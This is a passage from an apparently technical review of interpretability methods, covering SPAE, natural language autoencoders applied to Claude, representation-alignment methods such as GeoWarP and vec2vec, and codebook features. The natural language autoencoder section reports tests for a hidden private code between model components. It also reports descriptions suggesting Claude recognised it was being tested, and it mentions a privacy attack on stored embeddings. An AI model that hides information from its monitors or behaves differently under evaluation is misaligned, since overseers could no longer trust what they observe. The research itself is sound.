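| SPAE, all six layers | 597 | – | 4.41 |

Replacing learned codes with words left accuracy at about the level of random guessing. Adding the CLIP term more than doubled accuracy. On the same tests and with the same GPT-3.5 model that Liu and colleagues used, five SPAE words per image averaged 69.51% on two classes and 53.91% on five, well above LQAE's results with 256 words. Many of the words also fit the image. For a photograph of an espresso machine, the top layers include "presso" and "blender", and lower layers include "stove" and "koffie", the Dutch word for coffee.

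This improvement depends on image–text pairs. SPAE uses CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of them, so SPAE has supervision that LQAE did without. Yu, Cheng and colleagues present SPAE as a way to avoid training on such pairs, which is true only in the sense that the autoencoder and the language model don't train on them directly. The same approach could work for another modality only if a model had already learned to match that modality with words. SPAE also relies on CLIP's scores to determine which words fit an image. The rescaling always gives the best-scoring word a 1, so even an image that no word describes well has a candidate.

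Using words also makes the codes less efficient for storing detail. With 341 words, SPAE rebuilds images worse than a learned codebook with 256 codes, and it needs all 597 words to do better. Training also involves a trade-off between accuracy and image quality. Removing the perceptual loss, a term that makes rebuilt images look more like the originals, raised accuracy with the top three layers to 69.5% but worsened FID to 40.47.

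SPAE's most readable words describe only part of an image. When a language model had to write captions from the top five words, it often invented the content. Reasonable captions began to appear with 85 words, and complex scenes could require all 597. The additional words fit the image less well. The average CLIP score is 0.188 for the single top word and 0.158 for all 597, compared with 0.146 for a fixed vocabulary trained without CLIP, so only about a quarter of the improvement remains when SPAE uses all its words. These scores may also overstate how well the words fit, since CLIP both guided the training and produced the scores. A better test would be to have people predict what is in an image from its words.

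### Passing a model's activations through text

CLIP can score how well a word fits a photograph because it was trained on captions that people wrote. People can't write reliable captions for a language model's activations because they don't know what the activations represent. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, gives this as the reason for testing descriptions of activations indirectly. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

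*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied this idea to Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. As in LQAE, the codes are tokens from a vocabulary, but a language model writes them in sequence, whereas LQAE chooses each one separately by lookup.

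The loss is the average of ‖h − R(t)‖², where h is the activation, t is the text and R(t) is the vector the reconstructor computes from t. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression. No gradient can pass through the choice of words, so the group trained the verbaliser with reinforcement learning instead of copying a gradient past that step, as a VQ-VAE does. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

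The group measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

As with LQAE, this loss does not require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some runs turned to garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser's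 word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start. The readable style therefore comes from Claude's descriptions, which are guesses based on the passages because Claude never saw the activations.

The method uses about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so describing every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations instead. This helped detect an invented fact that affected a whole stretch of text, but it made a secret word harder to recover because the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at one position.

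### Whether the text means what it says

Even fluent text could work as a private code between the two halves of an NLA, with information hidden from readers in the order of the paragraphs, for example, or an odd choice of synonym. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses word analogies to provide further evidence that NLAs map activations to language in a structured way. These results suggest that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

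Even when the descriptions have an ordinary meaning, they often make false claims about the passage the model was reading, and the share of claims that were false stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that was not in the text. Such a claim can help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject.

The group checked this by deleting individual claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this pattern reflects how close each claim is to the right subject.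 True claims help the most because they are usually the closest, but the reconstructor does not check whether a claim is true.

They argue more broadly that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description contains two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second claim could then be false without affecting the score much, as long as its wording didn't push the reconstruction towards a different activation.

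#### Starting from false descriptions

An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), from the MATS research programme, supports this argument. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked Claude to write false descriptions for one of the warm starts. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the passage.

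| Measure | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although fewer than 1% of its claims were true. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's descriptions less accurate. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate.

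Part of the explanation may be that a few true details are enough. Even when Claude had to write false descriptions, it usually quoted the passage's last token correctly. Another NLA, trained on only the final paragraph of each normal description, which deals with that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the passage's subject in a consistent way that the reconstructor could learn.

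Training did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. In a separate run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, which disappeared within 100 training steps. That sentence was the same in every description, so unlike a false statement about the passage, it couldn't help distinguish one activation from another.

These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and larger NLAs seem to be more truthful. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the theme of a passage, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were true. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the experiment. The two groups used different judges, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference is another sign that better reconstruction doesn't always come with more true claims.

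#### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reward truth directly. After 500 steps of normal training on Qwen3-8B, they trained for another 50 steps with a language model as judge, rewarding claims the passage supported and penalising claims it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially with little harm on most other tests, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, probably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. The judge can check only claims about the passage, so this reward doesn't directly train the NLA to be accurate about the model's reasoning.

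#### Claims about what the model is doing

Claims about the model's reasoning require evidence from outside the NLA. One way to get it is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, converted both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

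In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave more odd numbers, which the user had asked for. This is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But both tests mainly show that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors with the expected effects. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the edit could work even if the original description of the model's state was wrong.

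The most convincing checks use evidence that the NLA didn't help produce. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they found some. The search could easily have found nothing, so this result supports the descriptions. But the paper presents this as a case study, so it doesn't show how often such leads are wrong.

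Evidence is harder to find when the claim is about a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations in which Claude never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represented only that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same pattern.

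Bazzani and Mossing avoided this problem by building tests with known answers. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge from a text when a book was written, a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained true information that the model didn't report when asked directly. Scores on the age of books improved over the first 100 training steps and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

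Another of their tests came closer to measuring whether the NLA's descriptions explain why a model acted as it did. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then asked a judge to decide, from the NLA's description alone, whether the square had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the NLA's design raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

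## Aligning separately trained models by the shape of their representations

The alignment methods described so far all train part of the system to match representations across two modalities. Another approach leaves two trained models unchanged and compares how they arrange their inputs. An image model trained without text and a language model trained without images may both place cats near dogs and far from aeroplanes. If they do, this shared arrangement can help identify which regions of the two spaces correspond.

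Suppose an image model's activations form clusters for cats, dogs and aeroplanes. The distance is 2 between cats and dogs, 5 between cats and aeroplanes, and 6 between dogs and aeroplanes. A text model has three unlabelled clusters, A, B and C. The distance is 2.1 between A and C, 5.2 between A and B, and 5.9 between B and C. Matching A to cats, C to dogs and B to aeroplanes gives a total squared difference of 0.06. Swapping cats and dogs raises it to 1.46, and the other four matchings give much larger totals.

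If the clusters for cats, dogs and aeroplanes were equally common, code frequencies could not identify the correct matching, because all six possible matchings would fit. Distances provide more information, since 30 codes have only 30 frequencies but 435 pairwise distances. They fail to identify the matching only when the arrangement is symmetrical, as it would be if cats and dogs were equally far from aeroplanes.

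Rotating a space leaves distances unchanged. If the distances between the same inputs were exactly equal in two models, a single rotation (perhaps with a reflection) would map one model's centred vectors onto the other's. Two of the methods below, mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP, therefore fit a rotation or a map close to one.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whichever modality they learn from. To test it, they took 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each one, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the image in an image model and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model, then measured the overlap between the two lists. Stronger language models had more overlap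 with the image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 images are too few to test the claim. In such a small collection, both models may have the same nearest neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without text, with the language model OpenLlama. The overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models from the same modality still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

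An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance. The overlap stayed stable when the group always compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The two models thus share an image's broad neighbourhood but not its nearest neighbours. Longer captions raised agreement only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

The trend towards closer agreement has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partially continued it on two older language benchmarks.

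Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper or wider models can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in measures of the whole space disappeared, but the overlap of local neighbourhoods remained. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that this "local" agreement is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is 1% of the collection. Their results with larger collections support this.

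Stricter tests give similar results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement weakened as the test required closer matches between similarity values, and that the advantage of larger vision models faded. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such criteria by strictness. The hypothesis claims agreement at the top of this ranking, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

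*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) supports the hypothesis with a theorem about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Separately trained networks of this kind learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the two modalities depict the same world and the training pairs within each modality relate the same states of that world. This condition is hard to meet because ordinary text leaves out much of what a photograph shows. Language models also learn differently, by predicting the next token, which may explain why they align only partly with vision models.

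### Blind matching, vec2vec and mini-vec2vec

Coarse agreement may still be enough to find a correspondence. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged an image model's vectors for each class and did the same with a language model's vectors for descriptions of each class. They then searched for the matching that best preserved the similarities between classes. This is a quadratic assignment problem, because how well a pair of classes fits depends on how all the others are matched. The number of possible matchings grows so fast that a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes.

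The study covered 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. Many of the problems had useful solutions, but accuracy varied greatly with the choice of classes, and the group developed a way to select sets of classes that were likely to match. The method doesn't need pairs, but it does need the images grouped before it averages them. This grouping is a form of supervision that an unlabelled archive lacks.

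*vec2vec* works on individual items but connects only text models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained it on a million vectors from each of two models, with each model given different texts. Small networks translate each model's vectors into a common space and back out. Adversarial training makes the translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones. Other loss terms penalize differences between a vector and the result of translating it into the other model's space and back, as well as changes in the similarities between vectors.

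The researchers tested 20 translations between five text models. Depending on the translation, the translated vector was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time. Leaving the vectors unchanged succeeded at least 99% of the time on six of the translations, but almost never on the other 14. These results support what Jha and colleagues call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that such a translation can be learned without paired examples. Their version covers only models with the same modality and training objective, so it does not apply to translation between images and text.

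Adversarial training was unstable, and the group reported the best of several runs. Without paired data, it is hard to tell which run is best. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the adversarial networks with clustering and a linear map. It needs 60,000 samples instead of two million and runs on an ordinary processor. Two collections with no text in common should still share recurring themes, so the method matches cluster centres across collections by comparing each centre's similarities to the other centres in its own collection.

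### How GeoWarP works

*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to images and text. Isola, who helped propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is a co-author. The method, GeoWarP, takes a set of vectors from each model, without pairs or class labels. It shifts each set so its average is zero and scales every vector to the same length.

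GeoWarP then draws 10,000 vectors from each set and uses k-means to summarise each sample with 30 centres. For each set of centres, it computes a table of similarities, Aᵢⱼ for the images and Bᵢⱼ for the texts, and adjusts both tables so that their rows and columns average zero. It looks for the matching π that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ B_π(i)π(j)

The sum is large when pairs of centres that are similar in one space are matched to pairs that are similar in the other. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how closely two similarity tables agree. GeoWarP repeats the clustering and matching 30 times with new samples and averages the results.

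The matched centres then link individual items. An image and a text get a high score if the text is similar to the partners of the centres that the image is similar to. GeoWarP uses these scores to assign each image a different text, which gives a set of provisional pairs, and computes the rotation W that brings the pairs closest together:

minimise Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is an image vector and yᵢ is the vector provisionally matched to it. In each of 100 rounds, the method draws new batches, uses the current rotation to match them, and computes a new rotation from the matches.

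In two dimensions, suppose three images lie on a circle at 0°, 90° and 200°, and their texts lie at 40°, 130° and 240°. The correct rotation is 40°. If the cluster step gives a starting rotation of 50°, the images move to 50°, 140° and 250°. Each image is then nearest to its own text, so the next fit gives exactly 40°. From a starting rotation of 150°, the best one-to-one matching pairs every image with the wrong text. The next fit gives about 159°, which leaves the matching unchanged, so further iterations give the same wrong rotation.

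The starting point also matters in practice. One experiment aligned DINOv2 with the language model Qwen3-8B and measured the fraction of samples closer than the true match (FOSCTTM). If 100 of 1,000 wrong captions lie closer to an image than its own caption, the fraction for that image is 0.1. Random matching scores 0.5 on average and a perfect map scores 0. Before refinement, matching 1,024 individual samples from a random start scored 0.432, while matching the centres scored 0.076. Refinement lowered the score for the centres to 0.020.

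The 30 image centres and 30 text centres act as two small codebooks, since k-means is a form of vector quantisation. Matching the centres gives the two codebooks a common numbering, as training does for CoDAAR's separate codebooks. But GeoWarP uses these codes only to find its first rotation. It replaces the centres on every repetition and keeps none of them. Its final map takes continuous vectors to continuous vectors.

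Coarse codes suit this purpose because the models' representations agree most at that scale. Schnaus and colleagues compared the two modalities at several levels of detail and found much stronger agreement between cluster centres than between items within a cluster. The ten main directions of variation in each space also accounted for most of the agreement on three of the four measures.

### Results on images and text

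The main test covered all 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models. The group trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They gave the vision model the images from one half of the examples and the language model the captions from the other half, so training never included both an image and its caption. The test set had 40,504 image-caption pairs.

| Method | Training data | Average FOSCTTM | Wrong candidates closer than the true match |
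|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | – | 0.5 | about 20,250 |
| GeoWarP | Images and captions from different datasets | 0.236 | about 9,600 |
| mini-vec2vec | MS COCO | 0.223 | about 9,000 |
| GeoWarP | MS COCO | 0.154 | about 6,200 |
| CLIP | 400 million image–text pairs | 0.0006 | about 24 |

GeoWarP beat mini-vec2vec on 17 of the 21 combinations, and vec2vec was usually near chance. An average score of 0.154 is clear evidence of shared structure, but the search still ranks thousands of wrong captions above the right one, so it is of little use for finding a particular image.

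The test with different datasets combined MS COCO images with paragraphs from another captioning collection, to address the objection that GeoWarP might depend on two halves of one dataset having the same mix of scenes. Most combinations did about as well as before. The losses came mainly from one way of using Qwen3-8B, in which the model writes a description of what the caption would look like and the method averages the activations for that text. This helped with short captions but did badly with detailed ones. Both datasets consist of people's descriptions of photographs, and the group acknowledges that much text on the web does not describe visual scenes.

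The maps do better at broad categories. The group classified each image by mapping its vector into the language model's space and choosing the nearest class description. Accuracy averaged 47.4% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The correct class was among the top five for 30.1% of images on CIFAR-100 and 26.5% on ImageNet-100, compared with 5% by chance. With the combination of models from the 2025 blind-matching study, GeoWarP reached 69.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.3% for the earlier method, even though that method had worked directly on CIFAR-10 data.

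#### Adding a few pairs

GeoWarP can use known pairs both to match centres and to fit the rotation. In tests on DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B with up to 20 image–caption pairs, its FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. The advantage fell to 5.4 times with 50 pairs and 3.2 times with 100, and had nearly disappeared at 1,000, the most tested. The competing methods that matched the score GeoWarP achieved without pairs needed 100 to 500 pairs to do so.

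This combination is unusually favourable. Without any pairs, it scored 0.020 in the tests of the method's design, compared with the average of 0.154, and reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10. The group also used it to examine design choices such as the number of clusters. The savings may therefore be smaller for a typical pair of models.

The group also connected the map to an image generator trained only on images. An automatic test used questions about each MS COCO caption to check the generated picture. With the text model MPNet and no pairs, 58.9% of the answers were right, compared with 68.6% after adding 100 pairs and 87.0% for the real photographs. MPNet's training data included MS COCO captions, though not paired with images. With Contriever, a text model that wasn't trained on those captions, the score without pairs fell to 43.5%, still above the 27.1% for an arbitrary map.

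### When the geometry does not match

Schnaus and colleagues also tested 14 pairs of data types from language and the sciences. GeoWarP aligned independently trained text encoders almost perfectly, with an average FOSCTTM of 0.0000. On the same task, mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 and vec2vec scored 0.4094, averaged over runs rather than taken from the best one. The group used 250,000 texts per model, a quarter of the number in the original vec2vec experiments, which may have contributed to vec2vec's poor score.

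Six of the 14 pairs stayed near chance, including tissue slides with CT scans (0.487), tissue slides with MRI scans (0.484) and galaxy images with their spectra (0.574). All six had a CKA of 0.25 or less. Across the 14 pairs, CKA explained 69% of the variation in the results, which supports the view that alignment depends on shared geometry. However, computing CKA requires matched samples, so someone with two unpaired medical archives can't yet tell from the archives alone whether a map is likely to work.

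High similarity does not guarantee the right matching either. In one dataset, which recorded gene activity and DNA accessibility in the same cells, the two spaces had a CKA of 0.86. GeoWarP separated the four cell types but swapped two of them, matching cells of each type in the first space to cells of the other type in the second. Distances had not removed the permutation ambiguity, and a plot of the aligned clusters without labels would not have shown the error.

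GeoWarP also depends on how often each subject appears in the images and in the texts. Its one-to-one matching pairs each image in a batch with a different text. If 70% of the images and 30% of the texts were about animals, at least 40% of the images would be paired with a text on the wrong subject, however accurate the current rotation was. A difference in the mix of classes also moves the cluster centres. The test with different captioning datasets shows that the method tolerates some mismatch, but not how it would handle archives with very different mixes of patients.

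For some pairs of modalities, a simpler method works better than GeoWarP. If one encoder can process both, its outputs may already be nearly aligned. When the same image encoder processed MRI and CT scans of the brain, the unchanged vectors scored 0.178, centring and rescaling them lowered this to 0.108, and GeoWarP scored 0.253. GeoWarP is therefore most useful when no single encoder can process both modalities, as with separate vision and language models.

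### A map without names

A rotation matches every direction in one space to a direction in the other, but it does not identify which directions correspond to concepts. Suppose a map correctly takes an image model's vector for a photo to a language model's vector for "a dog on a beach". The result is still a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the map does not show which of them reflect the dog, which reflect the beach, or whether the image model represents the two separately.

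In the classification tests, the names come from class descriptions that people supplied, and the map only finds the nearest one, whether or not it fits. The map's coarseness is also a problem for explaining a model. A nearby caption may correctly indicate an animal outdoors but name the wrong animal, and oversight may depend on distinctions at least as fine as that between two animals.

The cluster centres would be easier to name, since a person could read the captions around each text centre and look at the images around the paired image centre. The GeoWarP paper does not report trying this, and each repetition produces different centres. Even if the names were stable, they would describe groups of inputs rather than the features the model uses to compute its output.

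The near-perfect maps between text models have the same limitation. Jha and colleagues translated vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, where existing tools could recover information about the original text. This is a serious privacy risk for anyone who stores such vectors, because an attacker may not need access to the model that produced them. But recovering the information depends on the tools built for the known model, so translating between two models doesn't help if nobody can interpret the activations of either.

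## Training a language model to compute through codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, tried to make activations readable by inserting codebooks into trained language models, then training the models further until they could compute through the codes. Researchers can also fit a codebook to a finished model, as in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), but that model still computes with its continuous activations. With built-in codebooks, the later layers receive the codes, so a correct label for a code describes something the computation depends on.

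### Replacing an activation with a sum of codes

A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector through attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, and through a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Tamkin and colleagues gave each attention head its own codebook, applied to the head's output before it is added to the residual stream. They placed another codebook after the feedforward block. Some of their models have only the attention codebooks or only the feedforward ones.

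The lookup compares the activation a with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

It then replaces the activation a with the unweighted sum of the k most similar codes. For the earlier codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the activation (0.9, 0.2), the similarities are 0.98, 0.22 and −0.98. With k = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with k = 2 it is (1, 1). Adding the second code raises the squared error from 0.05 to 0.65 because the code has a weight of 1. A sparse autoencoder would have given it a weight of 0.2. Training therefore has to produce codes whose unweighted sums are useful.

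Each code is either on or off, which Tamkin and colleagues see as an advantage for interpretation. By contrast, a weight of 0.52 on a direction may mean that the concept is weakly present, or that the network represents uncertainty about whether it is present. The drawback is that a graded property, such as how favourable a review is, has to be spread over several codes.

The training loss has two terms:

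L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg[a])

L_LM is the usual language-model loss, −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. C(a) is the codebook's output, MSE is the mean squared error, and λ is 1. The second term corresponds to the codebook term of a VQ-VAE and moves the chosen codes towards the activation. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes often grew and made training unstable. There is no commitment term. The stop-gradient prevents the second term from changing the activations, which the group found important for preserving the model's abilities.

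The straight-through estimator carries the gradient of the language-model loss back past the codebook lookup. In a VQ-VAE the copied gradient bypasses the codes, but here it also goes to the chosen codes, though not to the others. The codes therefore learn from the prediction task as well as from the activations they replace.

The rest of the network has to train along with the codebooks. In one test on Wikipedia articles, a 24-layer model with codebooks on its attention heads predicted 46.2% of tokens correctly after full training. Accuracy was 31.2% when only the codebooks were trained and the original parameters stayed fixed, and 28.4% when the codebooks learned only to copy the fixed model's activations. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each version, but the gaps are large. Because full training changes the original parameters, the codes describe the retrained network, and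 the original may have worked differently.

### How much a codebook can carry

A choice of one code from 10,000 carries at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. In the smallest model that Tamkin and colleagues trained, a feedforward block outputs 128 numbers, which take 2,048 bits at 16 bits each, about 154 times as many. For k codes out of C, where order doesn't matter, the limit is

log₂ [ C! / (k! (C − k)!) ]

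This gives 91 bits for 8 codes out of 10,000 and 804 bits for 100.

These figures are upper limits, and the codes in use often carry less information. In the small model, the codebooks after the first and last feedforward blocks used only 11 and 247 of their 10,000 codes, which lowers their limits to 3.5 and 7.9 bits. One attention head's codebook used the most, 3,071. But starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the extra codes may help during training even if they end up unused.

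In a summary for the research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that prediction accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when the codebook reduces the information in an activation more than a hundredfold. The reduction is much smaller in the largest model they analysed. In each layer, its 16 attention heads output a total of 1,024 16-bit numbers, or 16,384 bits. With 8 codes per head, each head can carry at most 91 bits, which gives 1,456 bits per layer, about an 11-fold reduction. The model's feedforward blocks have no codebooks, so they stay continuous.

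### A machine with known states

It is hard to check whether a code has the right meaning in ordinary text, because nobody knows which concepts the model should have. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with an artificial task, predicting digits generated by a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. This one had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state had ten possible successors, chosen at random when the machine was built, and the machine moved to each with probability 0.1. A run through states 18, 00 and 39 became the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, a model has to combine two digits into a state and know that state's successors.

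The group trained transformers with four layers and four attention heads per layer. They then had each model generate sequences and counted how many of the transitions the machine allows. A next state picked at random would be valid 10% of the time. The bits column lists the value of the formula above for each codebook.

| Codebooks on | Codes chosen | Limit in bits | Next-digit accuracy (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
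|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 46.36 | 96.77 |
| Heads | 1 of 2,000 | 11 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 1 of 10,000 | 13 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 4 of 2,000 | 39 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 16 of 20,000 | 184 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 128 of 20,000 | 1,112 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

Most of the damage from adding codebooks doesn't show up in next-digit accuracy. The machine's moves are random, so even a perfect model would often guess the wrong digit, and the models' scores all lie within about a point of one another. The models differ clearly in how often they make valid transitions. Adding codebooks to the attention heads lowers that rate almost not at all. With codebooks on the feedforward blocks too, the model needs 128 codes at a time to come close to the original. That is one code for each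 of the 128 numbers being replaced, and the upper limit on the information the codes can carry is more than half the original 2,048 bits.

The researchers analyzed the model with one code per lookup. It is the easiest to interpret, but more than a third of its transitions are invalid. Their findings about its codes are evidence about a network that does the task considerably worse than an ordinary one.

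#### Codes for states

In the last three feedforward layers, some codes respond to a single state. Code 2543 in one layer is active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes respond to a state together with the first digit of the next one, and there are 686 such combinations. A layer has only 128 neurons (the individual coordinates of its activation), too few for each combination to have its own. Networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns over the same neurons, which is called superposition. The codebook can instead have a separate entry for each pattern. The 100 states alone could each have had their own neuron, so the combinations are a better test of whether codes undo superposition.

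To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues used each state code as a detector for its state. They set every neuron's threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code, then kept the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%. Single neurons are a weak baseline, though, and the paper doesn't test a sparse autoencoder, which also looks for overlapping patterns.

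According to the paper's appendix, nearly all codes in the first layer where the researchers could measure this were specific to one state or combination, but in later layers several states or combinations often shared a code. This is a weaker claim than the one in a summary from the Stanford AI Lab, which describes the model as giving almost every state a separate code. States that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit, so the later layers may represent what comes next rather than which state the machine is in. Some codes followed no pattern that the researchers could recognise. Others responded to all states with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although those states have nothing in common in this task.

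### Swapping one code for another

A code that is active in state 40 might still have no effect on the output. To find out, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those of another state and let the model compute the rest of its layers. They measured the difference between the resulting prediction p and the prediction q for the new state with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

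Suppose only two digits are possible, the model predicts them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and the correct probabilities for the new state are (0.2, 0.8). The divergence is 0.278 bits. If a swap changes the prediction to (0.3, 0.7), the divergence falls to 0.010 bits, about 3% of its initial value.

Across 500 random transitions, swapping the state codes in the feedforward layers moved the model's predictions most of the way to those for the new state. Swapping the codes that represent a state and digit together made the predictions almost identical to those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention layers, had much less effect.

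The result shows that these codes help cause the model's predictions. It is stronger than most evidence of this kind because the predictions the swap should produce were known in advance, and a merely disruptive change would not have produced them. But the result doesn't fully settle what the codes mean. If a code stood for "the next digit is probably 5 or 2" instead of "the machine is in state 40", the swap would change the predictions in the same way. States with similar successors share codes, which suggests that this is a real possibility in the later layers. A test could separate the two readings by using states with the same successors but different histories, and a later task that depends on the history. This machine has no such task, because its next move depends only on its current state.

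The model seems to store the state in several places, so when one layer changes, the others can make up for it. Swapping or removing a code in one layer may therefore have little effect even if the model uses that code.

### What codebooks cost a language model

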